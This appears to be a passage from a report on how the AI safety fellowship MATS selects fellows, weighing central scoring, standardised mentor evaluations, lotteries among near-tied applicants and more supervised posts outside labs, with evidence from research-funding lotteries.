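Some of MATS's recommendations for later cohorts would make ties matter more. One is to tell mentors which finalists have a referee at an AI safety organization, because this takes little effort and having such a referee predicts whom mentors rank. But knowing who had such a referee added nothing to MATS's predictions of how well fellows would do. Another recommendation is the hard cutoff for finalists. A cutoff at the 40th percentile would have removed about 33 of the 130 ranked finalists in MATS's table, a quarter of the people mentors wanted.

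A single rubric also means that one mistake can shut an applicant out of every stream. Suppose an able outsider applies to five streams, each of which overlooks such people 40% of the time. If the streams judge independently, all five will overlook the outsider only about 1% of the time. A central rubric that overlooks 20% of such people is more accurate than any one stream, but it shuts out about 20 times as many of them as the five streams together. Real streams select partly on the same criteria, so the difference would be smaller. MATS could reduce the risk by sending each stream a few randomly chosen applicants from below the cutoff, which would also show what the rubric misses.

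Central scores seem better suited to ruling out applicants than to choosing among the rest. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the language model MATS used to match applicants with streams seldom rejected anyone whom a mentor later ranked, but mentors ranked only about 3% of the applicants it recommended. Mentors still make the final choice at MATS.

### Evaluations that any employer can read

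Mentors now share their opinions of fellows mainly through private recommendations, which help most when the employer already knows the mentor. A standard evaluation, which some of MATS Research's interviewees wanted, could help fellows whose mentors have few contacts.

Evaluating fellows could also just add one more credential. Evaluations inform an employer only if good and bad fellows get different ones. Mentors already rate MATS fellows privately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but a fellow's ratings mostly move together. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow rates them higher on everything. Some fellows may really be better at everything, and the ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, an employer would learn less about a particular ability, such as working independently,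 than the form's separate headings suggest.

Mentors would probably also give higher ratings once employers could read them, because a fellow is often the mentor's co-author and a mediocre rating could keep the fellow from getting a job. If nearly everyone got a 9, employers would learn no more from the rating than from knowing that the applicant had done the fellowship.

Programs could publish each mentor's average grade alongside each grade they give, so that an 8 from someone who usually gives 6s would count for more than a 9 from someone who always gives 9s. But a cohort has roughly 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so most mentors would need years to build up a meaningful average. Until then, the form would make known mentors' opinions easier to find, but employers would still have to rely on whether they knew the mentor, as they do now.

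Evaluators also have to judge candidates by the same criteria. A technical hiring manager described a recruitment round that failed because the panelists had different ideas of a strong candidate, and these differences weren't visible in the final scores. The panel then wrote down its criteria and agreed on how much each one mattered. Volunteer mentors from different research areas would probably need to do the same.

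Employers could avoid some of these problems by looking at candidates' work directly. MATS Research's interviewees suggested training fellows on a large shared codebase, where they would propose changes for others to review, as engineers do at a lab. If the reviews were public, any employer could also see how a fellow responds to criticism, and people without a fellowship could contribute too. Someone would have to maintain the code and review beginners' changes, which would again take experienced people's time.

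### Drawing lots near the threshold

When selectors can't tell which of two applicants is better, knowing someone can easily determine who is chosen. A lottery prevents that. In the usual version, a funder sets a minimum standard and draws at random among everyone who meets it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have used a lottery.

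The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small research grants since 2022 by lottery among the applications that pass a quality check. About 60% of applications pass. In 2024–25, it received 1,116 applications and made 231 awards of up to £10,000, so an applicant who passed had about a one-in-three chance.

The lottery seems to have changed who applied more than who won. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose by about 70%. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, used data from two of the Academy's fellowship schemes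 to separate the lottery's effect from other trends. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond works for the Academy, so the study isn't fully independent.

A fellowship lottery might also encourage applications from people who assume they need contacts to get in. But MATS already rejects about 94% of its applicants, and more applications would mean more screening.

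The Academy has extended its trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out. The Volkswagen Foundation has some evidence on quality. In each round of one program, its jury picked 15 to 20 projects, and the foundation then drew the same number by lottery from all the eligible ones. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications. This is a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish minor papers from major ones. One of the program's evaluators thought that lottery winners escaped stigma mainly because the foundation was so well known. Fellows chosen by lottery for a little-known program might still face it.

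Selectors know something about borderline applicants, though not much. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) tested several ways of choosing a few extra papers from 10,625 that a machine learning conference had rejected. Papers with the highest average review scores later received more citations than a random draw would have produced. Because the draw covered all the rejected papers, this result is an argument against a very wide lottery, not against a lottery among near-ties. Scores may matter less near the cutoff. Wang cites a US health institute that once had extra money to fund 165 grants it would normally have rejected. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of grants above the cutoff.

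Wang also tested the idea behind a "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest of a panel. Choosing papers by how far one reviewer's score stood out did about as well as a lottery and clearly worse than choosing by average score. MATS mentors have something like a golden ticket, because one mentor's ranking is enough to get a finalist a place. But Wang's reviewers had only read a paper, while a mentor may have worked with the applicant for months.

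In its analysis of mentor ratings, MATS calls fine ranking within the top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork", which is a reason to try filling some places by lottery. In summer 2026, it could have kept its 100 clearest offers and drawn the other 26 fellows from the remaining 89 people whom mentors had ranked, giving each a 29% chance. If half of the people who would normally have got those 26 places were excellent, and 45% of the 63 on the waiting list were, the lottery would have admitted about one fewer excellent fellow. If only a quarter of the waiting list were excellent, it would have admitted four or five fewer. In practice, each stream would need its own lottery because every place comes with a particular mentor.

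In a 2026 online debate, a commenter suggested that MATS randomize entry among its best applicants for one round, mainly to find out how much the program helps. Ryan Kidd of MATS argued against the idea. He said that the volunteer mentors are MATS's main client, that the top mentors want to work only with the best people, and that MATS cannot make them take anyone else. He also considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows, so even a slightly weaker match could waste a strong mentor's time.

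Another commenter thought that the ranking of the best applicants was mostly noise, and that a random draw would be fair if MATS explained it in advance. People who qualified but lost the draw could get a certificate to show other employers. The commenter who had proposed the experiment agreed that the ranking was noisy, but still felt it would be unfair for the top applicant to miss out by chance. The evaluation specialist who had started the debate preferred to study past applicants near the cutoff, which wouldn't require a draw.

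Kidd's objection is a convincing argument against assigning mentors fellows they didn't choose. It is weaker against a lottery among candidates a mentor has already called acceptable, especially if mentors can opt out. Mentors would sometimes lose their first choice, and how much that matters depends on whether first choices do better than fourth choices.

A lottery would help answer such questions. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used New Zealand's grant lottery as a natural experiment on 88 researchers. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have reduced output by a third or raised it by more than a third. A few lottery rounds at one fellowship would probably be just as inconclusive, but several programs could combine their results.

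Some funders draw lots before anyone reviews the proposals. In 2024, a German foundation for innovation in university teaching drew 500 of 5,792 short statements and asked only those applicants for full proposals. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation and reduced estimated economic cost* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this cost 68% less than reviewing full proposals from everyone. Women's share of awards rose from 38% to about 47%, but the earlier round had been first come, first served, so this doesn't show that the lottery was fairer than ordinary review. Only 35% of applicants thought it was fairer. An early draw would work badly for a fellowship, because it would discard over 90% of the best applicants unseen.

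### More places outside the labs

Central review, shared evaluations and lotteries would mostly affect who gets existing places. Universities, government institutes and new nonprofits could add places and supervise work that no lab plans to do.

Fellowships already produce some of these employers. In 2025, MATS said that 10% of alumni who had finished before that year had co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that were still active, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Theorem Labs. The figure counts people, so two fellows who co-found one company count twice. It also doesn't show how many beginners these organizations supervise. Founders can enter the field without a lab's approval, but first-time founders still have to persuade funders, who probably ask for references too.

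There may be more willing supervisors than the hiring interviews suggest. For winter 2024–25, prospective mentors wanted about 143 more fellows than MATS had room for. Some of those mentors didn't meet its standard, and supervising a fellow for 12 weeks, with MATS paying the stipend and helping with management, is a much smaller commitment than hiring one. At MATS's current rate, stipends for those extra fellows would cost less than $3 million, not counting housing, computing and staff. Donors could afford that. By the evaluation specialist's count, at least $70 million has gone into AI safety talent programs, and Kairos, which hosts SPAR, recently raised $50 million.

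More fellowship places without more jobs would only move the competition to a later stage, where a mentor's recommendation matters even more. A permanent post needs a senior person who can supervise for years, and money alone can't quickly produce more supervisors. Longer supervised posts for junior researchers would help, because some of those researchers would eventually be able to supervise others.

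A university can offer years of supervision, but a lab may not give much weight to a professor's reference. A student could get around this by having a second supervisor from an AI safety organization, but would need a contact there. In policy, MATS Research's interviewees recommended placing people directly in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks, since much of what they need to know about government isn't written down. The people they met there could then recommend them for policy jobs. MATS Research interviewed fewer people in governance, so this advice rests on a smaller sample.

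New employers will help outsiders less if they recruit through the same few mentors as the labs. They could make the most difference in neglected areas such as theory. A rough estimate for 2025 put the number of theory jobs in the whole field at 26, so one new group with five supervised theory posts would increase that number by almost a fifth.
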